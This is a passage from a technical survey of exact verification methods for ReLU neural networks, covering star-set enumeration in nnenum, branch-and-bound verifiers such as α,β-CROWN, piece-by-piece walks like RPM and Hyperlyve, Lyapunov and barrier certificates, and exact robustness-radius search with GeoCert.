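Bak and colleagues built a faster version of exact star enumeration into a tool called nnenum. They added one optimisation at a time and ran each version on the 180 instances, on a laptop with a ten-minute limit per instance. The middle column of this table shows how many instances each version solved, counted from their full results. The last column is for one safe instance, property 3 on network 1-2.

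| Version | Solved, of 180 | Time on one instance |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 534 s |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 533 s |
| + computing each neuron's range | 131 | 233 s |
| + one known point per star | 147 | 116 s |
| + zonotope check before linear programs | 147 | 65 s |
| + ranges for a whole layer at once | 152 | 50 s |
| + shrinking the zonotope after each split | 166 | 43 s |
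| + 12 threads | 180 | 9 s |

The original algorithm takes all stars through one layer before starting the next, which is close to a breadth-first search. Depth-first search takes one star all the way to the output before returning to the others. It solved 34 more instances, and in all of them the property is violated, so the search can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe output. For property 2 on network 2-2, it took 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search ran out of time. On safe instances, both orders have to visit every piece and take about equally long. Stopping early gives only one counterexample, so the search has to finish to find the complete set.

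The baseline version decided whether a neuron splits a star by making two copies of the star, one with z_i ≥ 0 and one with z_i ≤ 0, and testing both for emptiness. Computing the minimum and maximum of z_i, as the original star algorithm does, takes less time.

nnenum can often skip one of the two linear programs that minimize and maximize z_i, because it stores a concrete point for every star and updates it along with the star. If z_i is positive at this point, the tool only needs the minimum. The neuron is active throughout the star if the minimum is at least zero, and undecided otherwise. If z_i is negative at the point, the tool only needs the maximum, and the neuron is inactive throughout if the maximum is at most zero. The tool needs both linear programs only when z_i is exactly zero at the point.

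**Zonotopes.** nnenum can often avoid linear programs by also storing a zonotope that contains the star. The minimum of z_i over a zonotope is a simple sum. If z_i is never negative on the zonotope, it is never negative on the star either, so the neuron is active throughout the star. However, cutting a zonotope with a half-space generally does not produce another zonotope, so the first version ignored the cuts, and its zonotopes became looser with every split.

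The remedy is to shrink the input box used to build the zonotope. In the example network, the box starts as [−1, 2]², and the third neuron's input x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −3 to 3. After the splits x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, the box shrinks to [−1, 0]² and the range becomes −3 to −1. This range shows that the neuron is inactive, without a linear program.

Bak and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the box. Linear programming finds the smallest box around the current piece, but this requires solving two linear programs for every input dimension. A simple formula that uses only the newest cut gives a looser box with almost no computation. The formula solved 166 instances, compared with 157 for linear programming.

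Splitting a star only makes it smaller, so a neuron that is active or inactive throughout a star stays that way in every star that comes from it. If the tool computes the ranges of all neurons at the start of a layer, it can skip these neurons after later splits. Some of this work is wasted, because the tool has to recompute the ranges of undecided neurons after each split.

The last step distributes the stars over 12 threads. With it, nnenum solved all 180 instances, the slowest in 408 seconds. The paper describes nnenum as the first method to verify all 180 instances, each in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. Checking property 2 on network 4-2 meant enumerating 484,555 patterns, which took 655 seconds on one laptop thread and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. In an earlier evaluation, every tool tested had run out of time or memory on this instance.

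Together these changes made enumeration much faster, even when the number of patterns was the same. For property 9 on network 3-3, nnenum and the original star implementation both enumerated 338,600 patterns, but nnenum took 88 seconds and the original took 12,576. ERAN and Neurify, which over-approximate the outputs and then refine the result, took 318 and 393 seconds, so enumeration would have seemed the wrong approach to this problem if judged only by the original implementation.

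On other instances, exact enumeration is the wrong approach. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, but on network 1-1 this score never exceeds 1. A coarse bound was therefore enough for Neurify to prove the property in 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10 seconds to enumerate the pieces. Property 7 allows every possible input, and nnenum searched hundreds of millions of patterns for about 100 minutes before it found a violation, while Neurify took 13 minutes.

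Bak and colleagues also ran nnenum on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It succeeded when the allowed changes to the image were small enough, but they concluded that enumeration is the wrong method for such networks because the number of patterns quickly becomes too large.

### Verifiers that return only a verdict

A verifier that only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" can dismiss many linear pieces at once. It can still be complete, because it can keep splitting into cases until each case contains a single piece. The main designs differ in how they postpone this splitting.

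**Reluplex** extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the input z and the output h, and at first treats them as independent. If the current solution violates h = max(0, z) for some neuron, the algorithm changes one of the two variables so that the equation holds. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only when repeated repairs fail. Marabou is a newer and faster tool based on the same algorithm.

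**Mixed-integer encodings** describe the whole network as one mixed-integer program. For a neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 selects the case:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = z. With a = 0, the first and third give h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Once we add the conditions for an unsafe output, verification becomes checking whether the program has a solution. If we let a take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle relaxation from the approximate star method.

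**Branch and bound** starts from such a relaxation and splits neurons only when the resulting bound is too weak. On the example network, the relaxation of the whole box has a minimum output of −2, which proves the property f > −3 without any split. The exact star method would still compute seven stars.

The bound of −2 is too low to prove the property f > −1, which is false, and the relaxed output of −2 at (0, 0) is not a real counterexample. We therefore split the third neuron. Where it is inactive, f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is never negative, which rules out counterexamples in four pieces at once. Where it is active, the relaxed minimum is again −2, but it now occurs only at (2, 2), where the true output is also −2. The search reports this counterexample and stops after one split, so it finds one corner of the triangle of counterexamples but not the rest.

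### Linear bounds on graphics processors

The strongest current verifiers replace most of the linear programs in branch and bound with linear bounds that are much faster to compute. For an undecided neuron, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, ReLU(z) is at least az for any slope a between 0 and 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Substituting these bounds layer by layer gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's output in the region. The minimum of this function over a box is a simple sum.

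For the example network, the third neuron's input lies between −3 and 3, so its output is at most (x1 + x2 + 2)/2. With slopes a1 and a2 for the other two neurons, we get

f ≥ a1·x1 + a2·x2 − (x1 + x2 + 2) = (a1 − 1)x1 + (a2 − 1)x2 − 2.

The minimum of this bound over the box is −6 when both slopes are 0, which is no better than interval arithmetic, and −2 when both are 1, which is the true minimum of f. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore optimises the slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to them. The β refers to additional multipliers that bring the inequalities from earlier splits into the bound. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

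α,β-CROWN came first in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct verdict earns 10 points, and an incorrect one costs 150. The 2026 results show what sizes of network the winner can now handle:

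| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the limit of about two minutes. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in 47, matching the totals in Bak and colleagues' tables.

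The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify, because a neuron that is always active or always inactive on the input region needs no case distinction. One network in the 2026 competition has only 275 parameters and belongs to a benchmark on controller stability. Two tools solved all 80 of its instances, but no other tool solved more than nine. Before proposing another benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about image networks trained to be easier to verify. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 of them were still unresolved.

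nnenum came eleventh of thirteen in 2026, and NNV, the tool that grew out of the original star method, came fifth. These placings do not measure exact enumeration on its own, since both tools try over-approximations first.

The competition also shows that a complete method can have a faulty implementation. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "safe" verdict usually comes without a proof that can be checked. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

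### What the full list of pieces adds

The main advantage of a full list is that it can be reused to check further properties over the same inputs. In the ACAS Xu experiments of Tran and colleagues, computing the reachable set took 95% of the time on average, and checking it against the property took the other 5%. Reluplex has to start again for each new property. Each star also keeps its link to the inputs, so the list can be restricted to any smaller input region by adding inequalities to the predicates.

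Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on network 2-8, which satisfies property 3. They had already computed its reachable set for that property, which consisted of 421 stars. They then posed a new property that forbids a "clear of conflict" score of at least 15.8 together with a strong-right score of at most 15.09. Of the 421 stars, 60 contained unsafe outputs, and constructing the complete set of counterexamples from them took about one second.

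A single counterexample shows that a property is false, but the complete set of counterexamples also shows where it fails and how much of the input region is affected. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining the network on examples from this set. The corner-based methods that link each output set to its inputs can provide the same information. With a verdict-only tool, one could exclude the piece around each counterexample and rerun the tool until no counterexample remains, but this also requires enumerating all the unsafe pieces.

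Exact results also help us judge approximate methods. When an approximate method fails to prove a property, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the property is false or the approximation is too loose. Tran and colleagues tested property 3 on 11 networks, and exact stars proved that it holds on all of them. The approximate star method also proved all 11 cases, but a method based on zonotopes proved only four, and one based on simpler linear bounds proved five. The failures of these last two methods were all due to loose approximations. Bak and colleagues found that the approximate star method proves 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu instances. Their exact results show that only 135 of the 180 properties are true, so the method proves about half of the true ones.

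Exact results can serve as a benchmark only when the exact computation finishes. Tran and colleagues also looked for the largest change to every pixel of a handwritten digit that provably leaves the network's answer the same. On a network with 140 neurons, the largest changes the approximate methods could prove safe were 0.0046 to 0.0048, while the exact star method reached 0.0058 before the computer ran out of memory. On the other four networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method did not finish within an hour.

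## Listing the pieces directly in the input space

The exact star method finds the pieces of a network while it pushes an input region through the layers. We can also list the pieces directly in the input space, each with its inequalities and affine formula, and decide afterwards what to compute from the list. A neighbour walk starts from one piece and repeatedly crosses sides into adjacent pieces. A layer-by-layer enumeration finds the pieces of the first hidden layer, divides each one using the neurons of the second, and continues through the last hidden layer.

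### Walking from piece to piece

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe a neighbour walk with these steps:

1. Run the network on a point inside some piece. This gives the pattern, its N inequalities and the affine formula.
2. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test a·x ≤ b, maximise a·x subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the others already imply this one.
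3. Each remaining inequality corresponds to a facet. For each facet, work out the pattern on the other side and add it to a queue if it is new.
4. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

Step 2 can require one linear program per neuron for every piece. A quick comparison with a box around the piece often finds most of the redundant inequalities first, up to 90% of them in Vincent and Schwager's tests. The algorithm also has to delete duplicate inequalities beforehand, because each copy would make the other look redundant and the facet could disappear from the list.

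The walk reaches every piece because a chain of facets connects any two of them. A straight line between interior points of the two pieces crosses only facets, unless it passes through a place where more than two pieces meet, and moving one endpoint slightly avoids such places. The same argument works inside a convex input region, where the walk does not cross the region's own sides. The walk can cover the whole input space, but *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) notes that many applications need only a small bounded region, and that a network may extrapolate badly far from its training data.

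On the example network, we can start at (1.5, −0.25), which has pattern 101. Its inequalities are x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1, together with the sides of the box. The other inequalities already force x1 to be at least 1, so x1 ≥ 0 is redundant. Crossing x2 = 0 leads to 111, and crossing x1 + x2 = 1 leads to 100. The third facet, x1 = 2, is a wall. If we always take the oldest pattern in the queue, the walk continues like this:

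| Piece | Neurons that switch at a facet | New pieces | Pieces already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | second, third | 111, 100 | none |
| 111 | all three | 011, 110 | 101 |
| 100 | all three | 000 | 110, 101 |
| 011 | first, third | 010 | 111 |
| 110 | all three | none | 010, 100, 111 |
| 000 | first, second | none | 100, 010 |
| 010 | all three | none | 110, 000, 011 |

The walk finds all seven pieces and never reaches the infeasible pattern 001, because no facet leads to it. It crosses each of the nine shared facets once from each side, so 12 of its 18 crossings lead to pieces it has already found.

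### Facets where several neurons switch

In this example, every crossing changes exactly one digit of the pattern. Gaines and Bi use this rule to find neighbours, as does *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), but the rule fails when several neurons share a border.

For example, a network with one input x could have two first-layer neurons with inputs x and −x, and one second-layer neuron with input ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The pattern is 101 for positive x and 011 for negative x, and all three neurons have their border at x = 0. A walk that starts from 101 and changes only the first digit reaches 001, which requires x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies both, so the walk would stop there and miss half the input space. Changing all three digits gives 010, which also occurs only at x = 0.

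Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that covers such cases. A neuron keeps its digit unless its input is zero along the whole facet. For the other neurons, the algorithm goes through the layers in order, recomputes the formula for each neuron's input using the new digits of the earlier layers, and chooses the digit whose inequality holds on the far side of the facet. In the example, the first two neurons switch, which changes the third neuron's input from x to −x. This is positive for negative x, so the third neuron stays active. If a neuron's new formula is zero on the entire new piece, both digits describe the same polytope, and the program needs a fixed convention to avoid listing the piece twice.

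### Refining the pieces layer by layer

The border of a later-layer neuron bends only where an earlier neuron switches, so the borders of layer l are flat within each piece of the first l − 1 hidden layers. We call each of these pieces a parent. Within a parent, the borders form a hyperplane arrangement that cuts it into cells. The cells of all the parents together are the pieces of the first l layers. The earlier illustration with a ring-shaped border has seven parents and 13 pieces.

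Stargalla and colleagues attribute a recursive algorithm of this kind to Balestriero and LeCun. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines it with the neighbour walk. The program, also called Hyperlyve, walks among the cells of one parent without crossing the parent's facets. Each time it enters a new cell, it solves a small linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside, and discards the cell if the ball's radius is practically zero. Otherwise, it finds the cell's facets and corners with Quickhull, a standard algorithm from computational geometry.

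Neurons that share a border are easier to handle in this method because the digits of the earlier layers are fixed throughout the parent, so every neuron of layer l whose border contains the facet switches. The method also has fewer inequalities to test, because each cell starts with only the parent's facets and one layer's neurons, while RPM starts with every neuron in the network. However, Quickhull requires a lot of computation in high dimensions, where Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to do better.

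### Memory, parallel work and early stopping

RPM can write each finished piece to disk and keep only its pattern in memory, at one bit per neuron. For a network with 512 neurons and 6.4 million pieces, the patterns take about 400 MB. Hyperlyve needs a list of visited patterns only within one parent, since cells of different parents never overlap. Processor cores can therefore work on different parents without communicating. A walk over the whole network can also run in parallel, but the cores then have to tell each other which patterns they have visited.

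Both programs finish pieces one at a time, so they can stop at the first violation. Vincent and Schwager tested property 3 on four of the ACAS Xu networks, using one processor core for each tool. On the two networks that violate the property, RPM took 0.01 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the face-lattice method and 0.7 to 4.3 seconds for Marabou and Reluplex. On the two that satisfy it, RPM had to visit every piece and took 20 and 32 seconds, which was about twice as long as the face-lattice method but still faster than Marabou and Reluplex.

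Early stopping is an advantage over methods that finish one layer for the whole input region before starting the next. Vincent and Schwager describe it as an advantage over all exact methods that work layer by layer, but the depth-first star search of Bak and colleagues works that way and also stops early, as does Hyperlyve. A neighbour walk can also visit pieces in different orders, and visiting them in order of distance from an input can find the decision boundary nearest to that input.

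Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, the tool of Gaines and Bi, on a machine with 64 processor cores. Each tool had to list all the pieces in a bounded region within an hour:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Pieces | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 s | 105 s | 4.6 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 78 s |
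| Lorenz Lyapunov | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | wrong result | 20 s | 4.8 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97 s | 72 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| SIS6 Lyapunov | 6 | 24 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 s | 4.6 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 37 s | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940 s |

The paper's headline speedup of more than 150 times is over Relucent on ACAS Xu. The speedup over RPM on the same network is about 44 times, and much of that could come from running in parallel on 64 cores. On networks with fewer than a thousand pieces, Hyperlyve was never the fastest.

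Yarbrough and colleagues blame RPM's two wrong results on the many borders that pass through the origin in these networks. Vincent and Schwager's rule for crossing facets should still hold there, so the error may be in the implementation rather than the theorem.

### Following a system over several time steps

A complete list of pieces is particularly useful for control systems, where the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Suppose a ReLU network F gives the next state of a system, x_{t+1} = F(x_t). The reachable sets discussed so far go one step forward in time. The backward reachable set of a target contains all the states that lead into the target.

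The backward set is the easier one to compute from a list of pieces. On a piece where F(x) = Cx + d, each inequality of the target adds just one row to the piece's half-space description, even if C has no inverse. The complete set of counterexamples to a safety property is a backward set whose target is the set of unsafe outputs.

To handle T steps, we can join T copies of F end to end into a single ReLU network with T times as many hidden neurons, then list its pieces in the same way. The number of pieces can grow quickly with T. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to imitate the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. One copy of this network has 248 pieces, and ten copies joined together have 33,946. Alternatively, we can compute the backward set one step at a time, using each result as the next target.

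### Regions of attraction and invariant sets

A region of attraction is a set of states from which the system converges to a stable fixed point. To find one, Vincent and Schwager first solve Cx + d = x on each piece and keep any solution that lies inside the piece. Such a fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of C have magnitude below 1. They then construct a small polytope around the stable fixed point, chosen so that a system starting inside it never leaves and converges to that point. They enlarge this polytope by computing backward sets.

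A system with one state variable shows how this works. On the domain [−2, 2], let

F(x) = ReLU(x + 2)/2 + (3/2)·ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

This equals x/2 on the piece [−2, 1] and 2x − 3/2 on the piece [1, 2]. The fixed points are 0, which is stable because the slope is 1/2, and 3/2, which is unstable because the slope is 2. The interval [−1, 1] can serve as the seed, since F maps it into itself. Going back one step adds the rest of the first piece and the states on the second piece with 2x − 3/2 ≤ 1, so the region becomes [−2, 5/4]. Another step gives [−2, 11/8] and a third gives [−2, 23/16]. The regions approach the full region of attraction, [−2, 3/2), but never reach it. Each is exactly the set of states that enter the seed within a given number of steps, so we can stop at any of them and have a correct region of attraction.

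Both slopes in this example are positive, so F is invertible. If a network is continuous and has a continuous inverse, the backward set of a connected target is also connected. The walk then only has to continue from pieces that meet the backward set. A network is known to have a continuous inverse if, for each size of top-left square block of the matrices C, the determinants are nonzero and have the same sign on every piece. The van der Pol network met this condition, although it was not trained to. For the ten-step region of attraction, RPM explored 2,735 pieces instead of 33,946 and took one minute instead of 16.

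The largest system in Vincent and Schwager's experiments is an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline using camera images. They joined a network that imitates the camera image, one that sets the rudder angle and one that predicts the aircraft's movement. For positions within 5 metres of the centreline and headings within 15 degrees of it, the combined network has 93,298 pieces, and listing them took 44 hours. They used the list to find two stable fixed points and an unstable one. After 51 backward steps, the two regions of attraction together consisted of 13,805 polytopes.

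An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If we can choose a control input u at every step, we can ask for a control invariant set, where some permitted u always keeps the next state inside. One way to compute it starts from the whole domain X_0 and repeatedly removes the states that cannot be kept inside:

X_{i+1} = { x ∈ X_i : F(x, u) ∈ X_i for some permitted u }.

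If the set stops changing, it is control invariant. On each piece, the pairs (x, u) that satisfy F(x, u) ∈ X_i form a union of polytopes, and projecting these onto x removes the control input.

Vincent and Schwager combined RPM with an existing toolbox to do this for a learned model of a pendulum with a weak motor. The domain covers every angle, speeds up to 180 degrees per second and torques up to 5 newton-metres. The network has only 217 pieces, but the iteration took 61 steps and 10 hours. The result is 958 polytopes in three separate parts, so no single convex set would describe it well.

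The guarantees for the aircraft and the pendulum hold only within these domains, and the paper gives no bounds for the van der Pol enumeration. In all three cases the results are exact for the learned network, but they don't show how closely it matches the physical system.

### Lyapunov functions

Hyperlyve avoids this gap by working with the system's actual equations, x′ = f(x), where time is continuous, f is smooth, and the system is at rest at the origin. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. Finding one proves the system is stable. Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network for V and check both conditions on each of its pieces.

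Since V is affine on each piece, it is enough to check that V is positive at every corner other than the origin. To show that V decreases, Hyperlyve has to prove that the maximum of its rate of change, g·f(x), is negative over each piece, where g is the gradient of V on that piece. Finding this maximum is not a linear program because f is generally nonlinear. Hyperlyve bounds f with linear functions and subdivides the piece where the bounds are too weak. Without enumeration, a verifier would have to bound V and f together.

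For example, let V = |x1| + |x2|, which four ReLUs can represent, and take the system

x1′ = −x1 + x1·x2, x2′ = −x2.

V has four pieces, one for each quadrant. Where both variables are positive, the gradient is (1, 1) and V changes at the rate −x1 + x1·x2 − x2. On the box [−1, 1]², this rate is negative everywhere except at the origin, and the same is true in the other quadrants. The proof does not extend to the larger box [−10, 10]², where the condition fails because the rate at (10, 10) is 80. Yarbrough and colleagues trained a different V, with two layers of eight neurons, that satisfies both conditions on the larger box.

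Their method alternates between training and checking. When the check fails, Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every piece with a violation, and training continues with these points added. In one early run on the Lorenz system, Hyperlyve and two general-purpose verifiers each found a first counterexample in about two seconds. The other verifiers stopped there, but Hyperlyve had found 221 counterexamples after 12 seconds.

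The next table gives the time for one check of a valid V. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU and treated the whole domain as one problem. The piece counts come from training runs with the same layer sizes.

| System | State variables | Neurons in V | Pieces | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example system on [−10, 10]² | 2 | 16 | 73 | 3.1 s | 9.8 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 16 | 37 | 6.5 s | 14.7 s |
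| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 10,868 | 11.7 s | 32.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 42 | 3,010 | 143 s | over 1 h |
| Epidemic model, 7 to 10 places | 7 to 10 | 24 | 107 to 184 | 3.2 to 3.3 s | over 1 h |

The networks for V are small, so they have few pieces even with ten state variables. The pendulum and the robot arm also have neural controllers, but these use a smooth activation function and are part of f, so Hyperlyve bounds them instead of enumerating their pieces.

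Yarbrough and colleagues say that their method proves stability throughout a bounded domain B, but the usual Lyapunov argument guarantees convergence only from sets { x : V(x) ≤ c } that lie inside B. The conditions apply only to points in B, and a trajectory that starts near the edge could leave B while V is still decreasing. Rounding errors also prevent Hyperlyve from checking the decrease right up to the origin, so it leaves out a box that extends 10⁻⁶ from the origin in every direction. The check alone does not prove that trajectories converge once they are inside that box.

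### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function h for which the set { x : h(x) ≥ 0 } contains all the starting states, contains no unsafe states and is invariant. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check exactly whether a ReLU network h is a barrier certificate while listing only some of its pieces.

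A trajectory can leave the set only through its boundary, where h = 0. Let w be the gradient of h on a piece. Under mild conditions on h, Ren and colleagues prove that the set is invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point on every piece that the boundary crosses or that has a facet on the boundary. To find the first such piece, their algorithm starts with a point where h is positive and a point where h is negative and repeatedly halves the segment between them. It then follows the boundary from piece to piece, skipping the rest.

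This works only if the boundary is connected. For h = f − 1/2, where f is the example network, the boundary consists of two separate bent lines, one through the pieces 100, 110 and 010 and the other through 101, 111 and 011. A walk that starts on 110 would find the first three pieces and miss any violation on the other three. The theorem is not restricted to a bounded domain, but "all pieces" here means the pieces along one connected boundary.

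Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for four systems with two to six state variables. The networks had 16 to 192 hidden neurons. The method determined whether each of the 24 was valid, while an earlier method verified five certificates for the two-dimensional system and none for the others. For nonlinear systems, the check on each piece uses a solver with a numerical tolerance. A violation reported by this solver may be a false alarm, so the method confirms real violations by searching for a point where w·f(x) is negative.

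Computation time rises steeply with network size. For the six-dimensional system, going from two layers of 8 neurons to two layers of 12 made the computation about 90 times longer.

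## The exact distance from an input to the decision boundary

A classifier with one output score per class chooses the class with the highest score. If it assigns class k to an input x0, the robustness radius of x0 is

r(x0) = min { ‖x − x0‖ : f_s(x) ≥ f_k(x) for some class s ≠ k }.

This is the distance to the nearest input where another class's score equals k's. At every smaller distance, k still has the highest score.

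The radius depends on the norm. The usual choices are the Euclidean norm ‖v‖_2, the maximum norm ‖v‖_∞ (the largest absolute change to any input coordinate), and the sum norm ‖v‖_1 (the sum of the absolute changes). For images, we can also require every pixel to stay within its valid range, which can increase the radius but not reduce it.

Many verifiers instead check whether the network is robust at a fixed radius ε. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) defines this using the margin, which is the score of class k minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at ε if the margin is positive at every point within distance ε of x0. This holds exactly when ε < r(x0), so we can use r(x0) to determine robustness at every ε, while a yes or no at one ε only shows whether r(x0) is larger than that ε.

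With several classes, k may tie with s at a point where a third class beats them both. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* that such points don't change the distance to the decision boundary if k is the only top class at x0. On the straight line from x0 to such a point, k loses its lead before the end, so it ties with some class closer to x0. We can therefore compute the distance to the nearest tie with each rival class separately and take the smallest.

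### What a single piece can tell us

All scores are affine on the piece that contains x0, so the points in that piece where classes s and k tie lie on a hyperplane. The p-norm distance from x0 to a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is |w·x0 + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This pairs the Euclidean norm (p = 2) with itself and the maximum norm (p = ∞) with the sum norm (p = 1).

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use this formula for two distances. With J_s for the row of the Jacobian that belongs to class s, they are

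d_D = min over s ≠ k of (f_k(x0) − f_s(x0)) / ‖J_k − J_s‖_q,

d_B = min over all hidden neurons of |(A_l x0 + c_l)_j| / ‖(A_l)_j‖_q.

The first is the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane, and the second is the distance to the edge of the piece. We leave out any hyperplane whose denominator is zero. The network is affine on the whole ball of radius d_B, which gives two cases:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest point of the decision hyperplane lies inside the piece, and the robustness radius is exactly d_D.
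- If d_B < d_D, class k wins throughout the ball, so d_B is a lower bound on the radius.

Suppose the example network assigns one class where f is above 1/2 and another where it is below. The input (0.3, 0.1) lies in piece 110, where f = x1 + x2. In the Euclidean norm, d_D = 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071 and d_B = 0.1. Since d_D is smaller, the radius is about 0.071. The input (−0.2, −0.1) lies in piece 000, where f is always 0. This piece contains no decision boundary, so we learn only that the radius is at least d_B = 0.1.

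In ordinarily trained networks, the pieces are usually too small for the exact case to apply. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss whenever d_B or d_D is below a chosen threshold at a training image. The table shows the percentage of test images for which one piece gave the exact Euclidean radius after training with this penalty, with the percentage for ordinary training in brackets. The fully connected networks have 1,024 hidden neurons.

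| Images | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| German traffic signs | over 99 (1.12) | 94.86 (0.14) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 11.22 (0.37) | 9.90 (0.04) | 0.09 (0.00) |

The penalty worked very well on the fully connected traffic-sign networks and hardly at all on the convolutional ones. It can still help when the single-piece test fails, because neurons that keep their sign around an image also make verification easier for other methods. In one experiment, a mixed-integer solver had up to two minutes for each of 1,000 digits. It decided about 1% of them in almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary convolutional network, and at least 99.3% in 35 to 79 minutes on networks trained with the penalty.

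A single piece can also give guarantees in several norms at once. Let ρ_1 and ρ_∞ be the smaller of d_B and d_D in the sum norm and the maximum norm. The sum-norm ball of radius ρ_1 and the maximum-norm ball of radius ρ_∞ around the input lie on the same side of every relevant hyperplane, so the smallest convex set that contains both balls does too. Croce and Hein compute the exact radius of the largest ball in any other norm that fits into this set. In the Euclidean norm, their result implies a radius of at least √(ρ_1·ρ_∞). At (0.3, 0.1) in the example network, ρ_1 = 0.1 and ρ_∞ = 0.05, so this bound is about 0.071, which equals the true radius.

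### Searching outwards from the input

When one piece is not enough, we have to search its neighbours. Croce and colleagues sketch such a search and stop it after at most five neighbouring pieces. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) develops the idea into an exact algorithm called GeoCert, which moves between neighbouring pieces and visits them in order of distance from the input. It works for every p-norm with p ≥ 1.

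GeoCert keeps a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the item with the smallest distance to x0. The items are facets between pieces and parts of the decision boundary. The search runs as follows:

1. Open the piece that contains x0. Add its facets to the queue, along with any part of the decision boundary inside it.
2. Take the nearest item from the queue.
3. If the item is part of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robustness radius.
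4. If the item is a facet, open the piece on the other side, unless it is already open, and add its facets and boundary parts to the queue. Return to step 2.

A facet is a polytope, so finding its distance from x0 is a convex problem. It is a linear program in the maximum and sum norms and a quadratic program in the Euclidean norm. The hyperplane formula is faster but gives only a lower bound, because the nearest point of the hyperplane may lie outside the facet.

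The table traces the search on the example network, starting from x0 = (−0.2, −0.1) and using the Euclidean norm. The last two columns give the range that must contain the radius after the search opens each piece.

| Piece opened | Distance at which the search enters | Nearest boundary point in the piece | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | start | none | 0.1 | none |
| 010 | 0.1 | (−0.2, 0.5), at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
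| 100 | 0.2 | (0.5, −0.1), at 0.7 | 0.224 | 0.6 |
| 110 | 0.224 | (0.2, 0.3), at 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

Pieces 010 and 100 each have a facet that leads into 110, and (0, 0) is the nearest point on both facets. The search opens 110 through one of them, so 110 is already open when the search takes the other. The next item is the decision boundary at a distance of 0.566, so the search stops with 4 of the 7 pieces open. The nearest facet that leads to any of the other three pieces lies on x1 + x2 = 1, at a distance of 0.919, so none of them can contain a closer boundary point.

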